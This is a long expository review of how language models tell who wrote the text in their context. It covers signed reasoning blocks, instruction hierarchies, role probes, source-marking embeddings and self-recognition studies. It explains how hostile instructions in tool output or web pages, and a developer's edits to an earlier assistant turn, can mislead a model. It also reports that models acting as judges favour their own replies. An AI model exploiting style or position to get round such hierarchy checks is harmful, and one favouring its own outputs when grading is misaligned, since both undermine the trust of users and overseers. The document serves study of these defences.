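The signature shows that Claude generated the reasoning, as AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. In newer versions, each block also records which model produced it, and on some models only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. The signature in these versions also ties a block to the conversation before it, including the system prompt, the available tools, all earlier messages and the previous reasoning block. If any of these has changed, the service rejects the request with a message that the block is "bound to a different conversation", unless the developer has chosen to have the service drop the affected blocks and continue.

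According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this last check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since the end of August 2026.

Suppose the cooking assistant runs on Fable 5.2, and its first reply is a reasoning block followed by the egg recipe. Going by the published rules, the signature check should not catch the developer's edit to the recipe, because the signature covers what came before the block and the edit comes after it. The request with "Why that long?" should therefore pass. Claude would then read its original reasoning, which may well mention six minutes, followed by a recipe that says eleven.

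Once Claude has answered, the new answer's reasoning block has a signature that covers the altered recipe. If the developer then restores the original six minutes, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the conversation has not changed since Claude produced that block, but it doesn't show that the earlier messages were genuine. A developer who removes all the reasoning blocks can edit the rest freely.

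Anthropic designed the check to stop other companies from training their own models on Claude's reasoning without permission, not to tell Claude about its past. Without it, a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. When the check fails, either the developer gets an error and Claude receives nothing, or the service drops some blocks, sends Claude the rest of the conversation, and gives the developer a list of what it dropped.

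The record of which model produced a block works similarly. Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, so when a conversation moves from Opus to Fable, Fable receives Opus's reasoning as part of the assistant's turn. Opus can't read Fable's reasoning blocks, so if the conversation moves back, the service removes them before Opus receives the conversation.

The service could also hold the whole conversation on its own servers, so that the developer has no stored copy to edit. Anthropic's Managed Agents work roughly this way: Anthropic's software manages the history, the developer adds events to it, and the agent's original system prompt stays fixed for the session. Such a service could record which sentences the model sampled and which came from elsewhere. But to pass this record to a model through any of the formats described here, the service would have to add more tokens, and the model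 could not verify those either.

Text from Claude Fable 5.1 also carries a statistical watermark, a pattern in word choice that adds no tokens or hidden characters. Like Ardoin and colleagues' signature, the watermark is copied along with the text, so it can't show which conversation the model wrote the text in.

### What developers tell models to assume

Since the model can't check the labels, its developers train it to treat them in set ways. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks system messages first, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. In the harmony format, the system message holds basic facts such as the date, and the company that builds the application writes its instructions in the developer message. The ranking only covers whose instructions to follow. The model is still supposed to trust its own earlier text, so a false assistant message could mislead it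 about what it has already said or decided.

Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the operator, the business that runs the application. If the two conflict, Claude follows the operator's instructions, and a later system message overrides an earlier one. But Anthropic also trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, even in a system message, so the company advises developers to state what has changed instead of telling Claude to ignore what the user said.

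Both schemes assign authority according to the slot the text is in, regardless of who wrote it. Anthropic warns developers never to copy web pages, retrieved documents or raw tool output into a system message, because Claude would treat that text as the operator's instructions. The developer has to label text correctly because the model largely has to rely on those labels.

Anthropic sometimes recommends a label that doesn't match the author. For example, a user may type a new request while Claude is still running tools for the last one. On most Claude models, the application can pass on the new request in a system message that begins with a sentence attributing it to the user. The user's words then carry the operator's label, and only that opening sentence shows that the user wrote them.

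Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that comes straight after a tool result, because Anthropic trained both models to resist instructions that attackers plant in tool results. The company tells developers to put the user's words in the user message instead, after the last tool result. The models may ignore the system message even though it came from the application and was labelled correctly, so the label is only one of the things that affect how a model treats a text. Position also matters, and Ye and colleagues argue that writing style can outweigh the label.

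## Does the model go by the role labels or by how the text sounds?

The model goes by both, but when researchers made the two conflict, how the text sounded usually had more effect on the model's internal state than the label did. Software attaches the labels, and the model has to learn what they mean from training.

### What training teaches about labels

In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts every token of an example conversation, but usually only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

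$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is in the assistant's turn and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues describe this practice, called loss masking, as standard for user text and tool output. In the egg conversation, the model's predictions of "Why that long?" don't count toward the loss. But the model uses the keys and values of those words when it answers, so training still changes how it processes them.

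Ye and colleagues speculate that this makes the two kinds of text different inside the model. Activations at the assistant's tokens have to predict the next token and also supply context to later ones. Activations at the user's tokens don't have to predict the next token, so they could specialise in comprehension. Ye and colleagues did not test this. If they are right, the model must recognise user text from the context window, because it never receives $m_i$. It could use the role label or the style of the text.

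The ranking of roles that OpenAI trains its models to follow goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which Wallace and colleagues compare language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training set from OpenAI, give the ranking a formal statement. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the replies that the higher-ranked roles allow, and $C_i$ the replies that satisfy the next role's instructions. Then

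$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message requires English and the user asks for a single sentence. The model can follow both instructions, so it should write one English sentence. If a web page then contains an instruction to reply in French, no reply can follow all three, and the model should ignore the page's instruction.

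Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule with reinforcement learning. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages that conflicted with higher-ranked ones, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised them to make it fail. A short program graded each reply. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human testers who adapted their attempts rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. The model also became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

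Other recent work changes the training examples or adds priority levels. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) runs each of two text-processing instructions as a Python program to produce a pair of replies for preference training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains with five levels and reports that earlier published methods went no higher than three or four.

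After such training, a model can score well on tests like those of Guo and colleagues without reading the labels, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the model goes by them. In their tasks, the hostile text is always in the lower-ranked message, so a model could learn to recognise hostile text wherever it appears. The team blocked one version of this shortcut, refusing anything that mentions a password, by including tasks which state that the password is not confidential and where a refusal counts as a failure.

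Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this on a GPT-3.5 model they had trained on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' method. Each system message set a restriction, such as telling a financial assistant not to recommend particular investments, and the user asked for what it prohibited. The team then added a sentence to either the user's message or the system message, cancelling the restriction. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before this training, the figures were 100% and 74%.

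A system message that sets a restriction and then cancels it is ambiguous, so a refusal isn't clearly wrong. But training on the hierarchy shrank the gap between the two placements from 26 points to less than one, which means it made this model less sensitive to the label.

### Position as a stand-in for role

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples to find out what models use in place of the role label. In each example, the system message gives a task and the user message contains the text to apply it to. One task is to classify a question as factual, opinion-based or hypothetical, so the right reply to "What if humans could live forever?" is "Hypothetical".

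The trained model kept to the system message's task more often, but partly because it recognised the kind of task. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the replies hardly changed, so the model seemed to be following whichever text resembled its training tasks. After they added swapped examples to the training data, success rose from 33% to 96% on one test of whether the model would protect its system message.

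But the retrained model used another shortcut, treating the text nearest the start of the context window as the instruction. In one test, the system message asked the model to check whether the user's text contained a password. The model passed this test despite every attempt to distract it, until the team put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the task. Its success rate then fell from 100% to below 50%, although the task still had the system label.

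To test whether the content of the added sentences had confused the model, the team replaced them with blank tokens, and then changed only the position numbers, which tell the network where each token is in the sequence. Both changes had a similar effect to the added sentences, so distance from the start was enough to weaken the instruction.

Wang and colleagues' remedy also used position numbers. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token normally has position $k+1$. They gave it position $k+1+d$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512, and fine-tuned the model with this gap. On the original training data, without the swapped examples, success on the same protection test rose from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma-2-9b. On one of the other tests, Llama did slightly worse, at 85% instead of 90%. Accuracy on ordinary password checks stayed within two percentage points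 of the accuracy with standard fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning the label tokens themselves helped much less, and Llama scored only 35% on the protection test. Wang and colleagues suspect that pretraining teaches a network to mark the first tokens of a text very well, whereas chat labels are rare in pretraining data. A gap in the numbering makes the boundary easier to find, but the model still has to learn which side to obey.

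### Role probes

We can't tell from a model's replies alone whether it misread a label or read it correctly and disregarded it. Ye and colleagues therefore examined the model's activations using classifiers called role probes, which identify the role the model assigns to each token.

In real conversations, the style of the text almost always matches its role label. Users ask questions, and a model's reasoning reads like notes to itself. A probe trained on such text could succeed by detecting style alone. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text, each 1,024 tokens long, and put every passage under each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the words were the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the label changed the activations at those words. The team left out the activations at the label tokens and used filler text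 so that the probe could not infer the label from position.

The probe itself is a simple formula. From the activations $h$ at one token, it computes a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

Training fits the weights $w_r$ and the offsets $b_r$. A token's reasoning score, for example, is the probability that the probe assigns to the reasoning role.

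Ye and colleagues then ran gpt-oss-20b on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, which included the model's own reasoning. They ran it with the correct labels, with no labels, and with everything inside a single user message. The scores are averages over tokens from a middle layer:

| Text | Score shown | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
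| User's messages | user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's replies | assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probe was trained only on web text, so its success on the correctly labelled conversation suggests that what it learned applies more generally. But its scores barely depended on the labels. When the whole conversation was labelled as the user's, the probe gave the reasoning a score of only 2% as user text.

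After the tomato conversation, Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 conversations and four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model wrote its own assistant replies. With correct labels, the users' messages scored between 84% and nearly 100% as user text. With a tool label, the same messages still scored 76% to 88% as user text and no more than 20% as tool output. The assistant's replies scored 85% to 98% as assistant text under the tool label. The pattern held from early to late layers. Ye and colleagues also found that text imitating a trusted role can gain that role's authority, and that the probe scores predict when this will happen.

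For system messages, position mattered more than style. The team removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system message, correctly labelled, 100 tokens in. Unlabelled text at the very start scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell almost steadily after that. The real system message scored about 5%. This message normally comes at the start, so gpt-oss-20b may have been trained on few examples with it elsewhere. Still, the result fits the shortcut Wang and colleagues found in a smaller model's behaviour.

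The scores also help predict what the model will do. Ye and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 prompts in which the system message and the user disagreed. The ratio of system score to user score, measured before the model wrote anything, predicted whether it would side with the user with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length.

### What the probes can miss

The probe results don't quite establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that a model has no separate representations for "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". A linear probe measures activations along only a few directions, and style can shift the activations a long way in those directions while the label remains readable in others. Ye and colleagues concede in a footnote that the two signals are the same only "up to overlapping linear projections". A probe trained on text with deliberately mismatched labels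 and styles might recover the label without difficulty.

A large effect can also look small when percentages are near 100. On gpt-oss-20b, moving the users' messages from a user label to a tool label lowered their average user score from 99.7% to 87.6%, which is a drop in odds from about 330:1 to about 7:1. On gpt-oss-120b, the odds fell only from about 7:1 to 6:1. These odds are rough because they come from averages over many tokens. The label therefore had some influence in both models, and perhaps a large one in gpt-oss-20b.

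A small shift in the activations can also accompany a large change in behaviour. In an experiment in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Qwen-72B reviewed claims from 30 maths problems it had got wrong. When a claim was labelled as stored memory, the model corrected it 70% of the time, 53 percentage points more than in the baseline condition. Yet relabelling moved the average final-layer activations by a cosine distance of only about 0.02, and a linear classifier trained on them could not predict which errors the model would correct. However, 30 problems gave the classifier little data to learn from.

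The probe study tested four open-weight models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may differ, and outsiders can't probe their activations. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes similar probes for a Qwen model and a Gemma model. These probes scored how much a user message resembled system text, and the scores detected prompt injection with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82. That is better than chance, but the paper calls the result exploratory, and the scores didn't measure how much tool output resembled a user.

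### Evidence that labels change the processing

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that labels matter. The researchers gave 25 open models the same 150 short, neutral descriptions in an assistant, a user or a system message. The descriptions contained no "I" or "you", no role names and no instructions. Because the researchers supplied the texts, the study tests whether models register the label, not whether they recognise their own writing.

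For each text, Li and colleagues measured the distances between the activations in the three versions and computed

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

where $D_{US}$ is the distance between the user and system versions, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. A small $R_A$ means that the assistant version stands apart. They computed the same ratio for the other two roles, and counted a layer as marking the assistant's text if $R_A$ was the smallest of the three in at least 80% of the test texts. Thirteen of the 25 models had such a layer beyond the first third of the network.

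The team also asked each model who had written the message. Seven models answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for the assistant version than for either of the others. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for text under the assistant label and at most 0.07 for the same text under another label. All seven models were among the thirteen. In the other twelve, the assistant label changed the activations no more than swapping a user label for a system label did.

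To check whether the models used these differences, the researchers edited the activations. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the assistant and user versions differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values in those directions with the user version's. They tested six models, one of them both with and without reasoning, and in every case the edited model said "you" at most 7% of the time. The same edit in eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The edited models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edit had not simply broken them.

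Some models also used the label when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, a message announced that its writer would set the secret number. The model was supposed to invite guesses if the message had the assistant label, and to guess if it had the user label. Wherever the editing changed the model's part in the game, it did so in the direction Li and colleagues had predicted.

The label that matters here may include formatting as well as a word such as "assistant". Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block into the assistant's earlier messages. Removing this block lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10 when the model answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it still attributed 63% of the messages to itself. In the two gpt-oss models, hiding the extra formatting weakened the effect but did not remove it.

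Both Ye and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. In Li and colleagues' study, the models identified 77% and 97% of the texts under the assistant label as their own, respectively, after reasoning. Those texts were neutral, so their style gave no clue to who wrote them. Ye and colleagues put the label in conflict with a strong style, and the style mattered more. The two sets of results are compatible because a model can have learned to use a label and still give it less weight than style.

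### Marking the source on every token

In an ordinary chat template, only a few tokens at the edge of a message carry the role label, and the model has to infer the source of the hundreds of tokens that follow from them. Some researchers have instead changed the network so that every token is labeled with its source.

The list of numbers that a model looks up for each token, its embedding, is normally the same whoever wrote the token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list that depends on the source:

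$$e_i = E^{\text{tok}}[x_i] + E^{\text{seg}}[r_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the token and $r_i$ is its source, which is system, user, data or the model's output. The network learns one list for each source during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues tested several Llama models and report that average robustness to attacks rose by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) found the benefit of this design less consistent. It distinguishes only instructions from data, and it marks data by rotating its embeddings. The method splits each data embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$, a 90-degree rotation. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to learn, but the network needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated embeddings.

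To test this, Zverev and colleagues inserted an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. Rotation raised this score by 12.3 points for Llama 2 7B and 44.1 points for Mistral 7B, compared with standard models that had special markers and an explanatory prompt. Gains for the other models fell in between. Wu and colleagues' design gave no consistent gain on the same test. Most models remained about as useful as before, though Mistral followed fewer legitimate instructions on one measure.

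Linear probes suggest why the two designs differ. In a standard Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could reliably separate instructions from data only after several layers. With Wu and colleagues' added lists, the separation was perfect at the start but dropped to about the standard model's level in later layers. With rotation, it was also perfect at the start and stayed higher than in the other designs. Zverev and colleagues then gave the inserted instructions unrotated embeddings while leaving them in the data part. The model carried them out almost twice as often, so the rotation caused at least part of the improvement.

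Rotation did not make the boundary secure. It cut the average success rate of hostile instructions inside documents from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but made no difference on another, in which users tried to break the system's rules. Both teams tested only single exchanges, on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

These designs change the equivalence between writing and reading, because the model's state now also depends on a second sequence that the text can't alter:

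$$s_n = F_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_n;\; r_1, \ldots, r_n)$$

Someone who controls only the words cannot change $r_i$, even by imitating the assistant's style. But the application sets the values, and if it marks everything in the assistant's turn as the model's output, "Leave it for eleven minutes" will get that mark too. A service that recorded what the model had sampled could give inserted text a different value. Neither team tried this, and the model would need training to use it.

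### What software imposes and what the model learns

Software decides which label each message gets, and it can also add a gap in the position numbers or rotate an embedding, but how these markings affect the model's replies depends on training. Qwen3.8-27B marks assistant messages at every layer, while Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which have the same architecture, don't pass the test at all. Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on tasks with tools makes the difference, because a model working through such a task benefits from keeping its own records apart from everything else. They propose testing this by comparing versions of a model from before and after such training.

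The model also learns to identify roles from cues that nobody designed. In its training data, system messages tend to come first and reasoning tends to sound like reasoning, so position and style predict the role about as well as the label does. These cues rarely conflict in ordinary conversations, so training on them does little to make the model favor the label. The developer's eleven-minute sentence has the assistant's label and could easily have the assistant's tone, so a model that relied on either cue would attribute it to the assistant.

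## Can a model recognise its own writing when nothing says who wrote it?

Some models can tell their own writing from a person's. They are much worse at telling it from another assistant's, and they often identify a text as their own because they rate it highly. Suppose a user pastes two egg recipes into a message, one from a cookbook and one that the model wrote last week. Both recipes appear under the user's label, so the model can use only the wording to work out which one it wrote.

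### Two ways to ask

Researchers either show a model two texts and ask which one it wrote, or show it a single text and ask whether it is the author. In the paired test, random guessing is right 50% of the time. Many models favour the first or second option regardless of which text is theirs, so researchers usually show each pair in both orders.

A model can do well on tests that pair its text with text from another source without knowing anything about its own writing. If its recipes are longer or clearer than a cookbook's, for example, it can simply pick the longer or clearer one. A weak model that always picks the better text will score below 50% when its writing is paired with a stronger model's, and such scores help researchers detect this strategy.

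With a single text, the model's readiness to say yes matters too. Suppose it claims 30% of its own texts and 10% of everyone else's. Its answers carry some information, which shows up in a score that gives the two kinds of text equal weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{own}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{other})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.6$$

But if the model wrote only one text in ten, its plain accuracy is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84, which is lower than the 0.90 it would get by always answering no.

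### Conflicting results in 2024

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 2,000 news articles. When GPT-4 was shown one of its own summaries beside one by a person or one of the other two models, it picked out its own 73.5% of the time. All three models found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of the two stronger models.

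When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance. It rarely answered "yes" when asked whether it had written a summary, even when it had, but the team could still measure its recognition by comparing the probability it gave to "yes" after each text. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer "yes" for every summary.

Laine and colleagues published a harder test the same year, as part of their Situational Awareness Dataset. A model reads the opening of a human text, writes a continuation, and later has to tell its continuation from the human one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance.

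Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, reached a negative conclusion. They based their test on the security questions that banks ask customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should reveal which model was answering, such as a request to invent an entity and give it three unique attributes. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each tried to pick its own answer out of two, three or five. The team removed answers that named a model or its maker.

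Davidson and colleagues found that some models picked out their own answers more often than chance, while others did so well below chance. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. The models largely agreed on whose answers to claim as their own, and the resulting ranking resembled public leaderboards. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred, without mentioning authorship. The researchers concluded that the models were picking the answer they judged best.

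On a few questions, some models recognised their own answers with accuracy above 90%. These answers often had a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting that identified the model. But no more than five of the models scored above 70% on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

### A chat model and its base model

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) gave one small model about 1,000 texts from each of four collections: two sets of news summaries, a set of answers based on Wikipedia articles, and continuations from Laine and colleagues' dataset.

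When given pairs of texts, the model could at first tell its own from human ones in all four collections, and from other models' in three. Then the researchers noticed that its texts were usually longer and that it was using length to identify them. After they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could barely tell its own writing from other chat models' writing. It could still tell its own from human writing, though mostly less well than before.

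They also tested the base model from which Meta had made the chat model. On trimmed pairs, it scored at or near chance. On untrimmed news summaries it did worse, partly because it attributed the longer text to someone else when the longer text was usually its own. The chat model attributed the longer text to itself.

In the single-text test, the researchers counted how often a model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human-written one. This comparison removes the effect of a general tendency to answer yes or no.

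| Collection | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| News highlights (CNN) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries (BBC) | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model's score on the Wikipedia answers is within the range of chance. The other three are above it, though not by much.

Surprise does not explain these results. The chat model's own texts were much less surprising to it than human ones, and in most comparisons it would have scored higher by choosing the less surprising text as its own. Yet its answers had almost no correlation with surprise. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that it relied on knowledge of its own style acquired in post-training.

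The contrast with the base model indicates that post-training taught the chat model something about what its replies look like. But other companies train their assistants towards similar replies, and after trimming, the model could hardly tell its own texts from theirs. It may have learned how assistants write in general, with little that is specific to Llama.

### A direction for "I wrote this"

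Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the model's judgment in its activations. They took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had attributed correctly. For each text they recorded the activations just before the model answered whether it was the author. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{own}} - \bar{a}_{\text{human}}$$

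They removed the part of $v$ that only prepares the model to output a particular letter, "Yes", or a word like "my", and scaled the rest to length one.

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations at layers 14 to 16 made the model claim to have written every text in the test, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. The effect also appeared in open conversation. When asked who wrote a news report about election lawsuits, the unaltered model suggested a journalist, but with $v$ added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

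A strong push can force a model into behaviour that it would normally produce by other means, so the researchers also removed the direction:

$$a \leftarrow a - (a \cdot v)\,v$$

The share of texts the chat model claimed to have written fell from about 50% to under 30%. Its answers to unrelated questions did not change, and neither did the base model's answers about authorship. So the chat model uses this direction when it claims to have written a text.

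The direction affects how the model reads a text as well as how it answers. In another experiment, the researchers added $v$ only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to those of the answer, and the model became more likely to claim to have written that text. In the paired test, the same intervention could switch the model's choice from one text to the other, although the answer there was just "1" or "2".

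$v$ is a weak detector of authorship. On the continuations, how strongly the model's own text activated $v$ had a correlation of only about 0.11 with how likely the model was to claim that text. Removing $v$ from the text's tokens lowered the model's confidence in the right answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. The texts that activated $v$ most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical, so $v$ seems to measure how well a text suits an assistant more than who wrote it.

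### One text at a time

In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues ran the single-text test on ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts, so a model that always answered no would score 90%. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500.

Most of the models tended to deny authorship. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed a text as their own. GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of all texts, and Gemini mostly answered no for the short texts and yes for the long ones. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". A model that follows this principle may answer no even when it has some evidence that it wrote the text.

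A model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognise its own writing, as the imaginary model that claimed 30% of its own texts and 10% of the others' would. Bai and colleagues' second measure, the F1 score, was under 30% for all ten models. The imaginary model would get 27%, and a model that claimed every text would get 18%. The results therefore rule out strong recognition, but weak recognition remains possible.

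Bai and colleagues also asked the models to name the author from a list of the ten. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as by guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the models often associated good writing with those two families.

A model that recognises its own style can still fail the naming test if it gets its own name wrong. GPT-5 once rejected "gpt-5" on the list as a model that did not exist yet, and GLM-4.5 introduced itself as Claude in half of its runs. But the yes-or-no question does not require a name, so a model that recognised its style could have done well on it. Telling the models which ten candidates were possible hardly improved their answers to that question.

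Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, asked whether a model's activations separate its own texts from others even when its answers don't. On single texts, Qwen3-8B was right 39.4% of the time on average, and two other small models were right just under 49% of the time. The team then took the activations $h$ at the last token and found, from labelled examples, a set of directions $V_s$ typical of the model's own texts and another set $V_o$ typical of other texts. They attributed a new text to the model if

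$$\lVert V_s^{\top} h \rVert > \lVert V_o^{\top} h \rVert$$

and then edited $h$ so that the model gave the matching answer. Accuracy rose to 83.3% for Qwen, 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 88.0% for a DeepSeek model.

Zhou and colleagues' formula made the decision, and the editing only made the model output it, although they describe this as awakening an ability the models already had. The experiment does show that the activations contain usable evidence, as Ardoin and colleagues' classifier also did for human and machine summaries. The evidence was much weaker for telling one model's text from another's. With the method, Qwen's accuracy was 99.5% against human texts and 65.7% against Llama's.

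They attribute the gap between activations and answers to information lost when the model turns its final activations into token probabilities. This is doubtful, because the vocabulary has far more entries than the activations have numbers, so the full set of probabilities normally preserves nearly everything in $h$. A simpler explanation is that nothing in ordinary training connects this evidence to the words "Yes" and "No". Fine-tuning can supply that connection. After Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on examples from 500 articles, both were right on more than 90% of pairs.

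### Finding the part that someone changed

The developer's edit to the egg recipe is a different problem, because most of the text is still the model's own. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues tested a similar case in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, using six frontier models and 36,000 stories. One model wrote a story, a second rewrote part of it, and the first then had to identify which part had changed.

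The models did better than chance throughout, by a margin that depended heavily on which two models were involved. One model might easily find another's edits while the other struggled to find the first model's. Edits were harder to find in longer stories and near the beginning or end of a story.

A rewritten passage can clash with the sentences around it, and any careful reader might notice the clash. To isolate self-recognition, a researcher would have to compare the first model's score with the score of a model that wrote neither the story nor the edit. The task instructions also state that something has changed, so the model only has to find where. The cooking assistant gets no such warning when the user asks "Why that long?", and the task doesn't test whether a model notices an insertion in its own turn unprompted.

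### Why the studies disagree

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, varied the design of the test while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. They used 21 models and four kinds of writing: summaries, open conversation, answers to safety questions, and code. They showed the texts in pairs or singly, and placed them in a user message or in earlier assistant turns.

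Median accuracy was higher for pairs than for single texts, and higher when the texts were in a user message than in assistant turns. Results also varied widely by kind of writing, and most of the reasoning models did best on the safety questions. A study of pairs of news summaries and a study of single essays could therefore easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Quality accounted for a good part of the models' accuracy. The team measured quality with scores from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous replies. Models were almost always right when the other writer was much weaker, and did worse than chance when it was stronger. In the paired test with texts in a user message, the judging model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Arena points it scored above the other writer. When the team asked which text was better instead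 of who wrote it, the two sets of answers matched closely, with one explaining 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of writing.

Davidson and colleagues had also found this habit, but St. Amand and colleagues could estimate how accurate models would be without it. They fitted a line to each model's results and used it to estimate the model's accuracy when the other writer had the same leaderboard score. In the same paired test, this estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 model configurations, and significantly so for 17 of them. Most models therefore seem to recognise something besides quality, though this could partly be length or correctness, which the team did not control for.

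The condition most like the egg conversation is a single text in the assistant's turn. In that condition, every model's estimated accuracy at telling its own writing from an equally strong writer's was within five percentage points of chance.

Results also depend on who wrote the other text. GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best at telling their own writing from people's, whose news summaries differ from an assistant's in obvious ways. Bai and colleagues used only texts by other models. In that comparison, a model has to detect how its writing differs from that of its competitors, whose developers may have trained them on similar data with similar aims.

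### Recognition and preference

Whether models recognise their own text matters in practice because developers use them as judges. A company may have one model grade replies from several, including its own, and many studies have found that judges favour their own replies. Panickssery and colleagues asked whether they do so because they recognise their own writing.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and found that the models' preference for those summaries rose and fell roughly linearly with recognition. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, followed the same trend. In another experiment, they labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. When the labels were swapped on one of the two news collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary with their own label. On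 the other collection, the swap made no clear difference.

As Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge, this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A model that answers both questions by picking the text it rates higher would produce the same correlation.

St. Amand and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they changed which text a model regarded as its own and its preferences shifted to match. They trained gpt-oss-20b to claim text that Qwen had written, then had it rank replies from many models. Qwen's replies rose by an average of 1.14 places. When they trained Qwen to claim text from gpt-oss-120b, that model's replies rose by 0.33 places in Qwen's rankings. But when they trained three models to recognise their real output, only two favoured it more in these rankings. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, favoured its own text less in five of seven training conditions.

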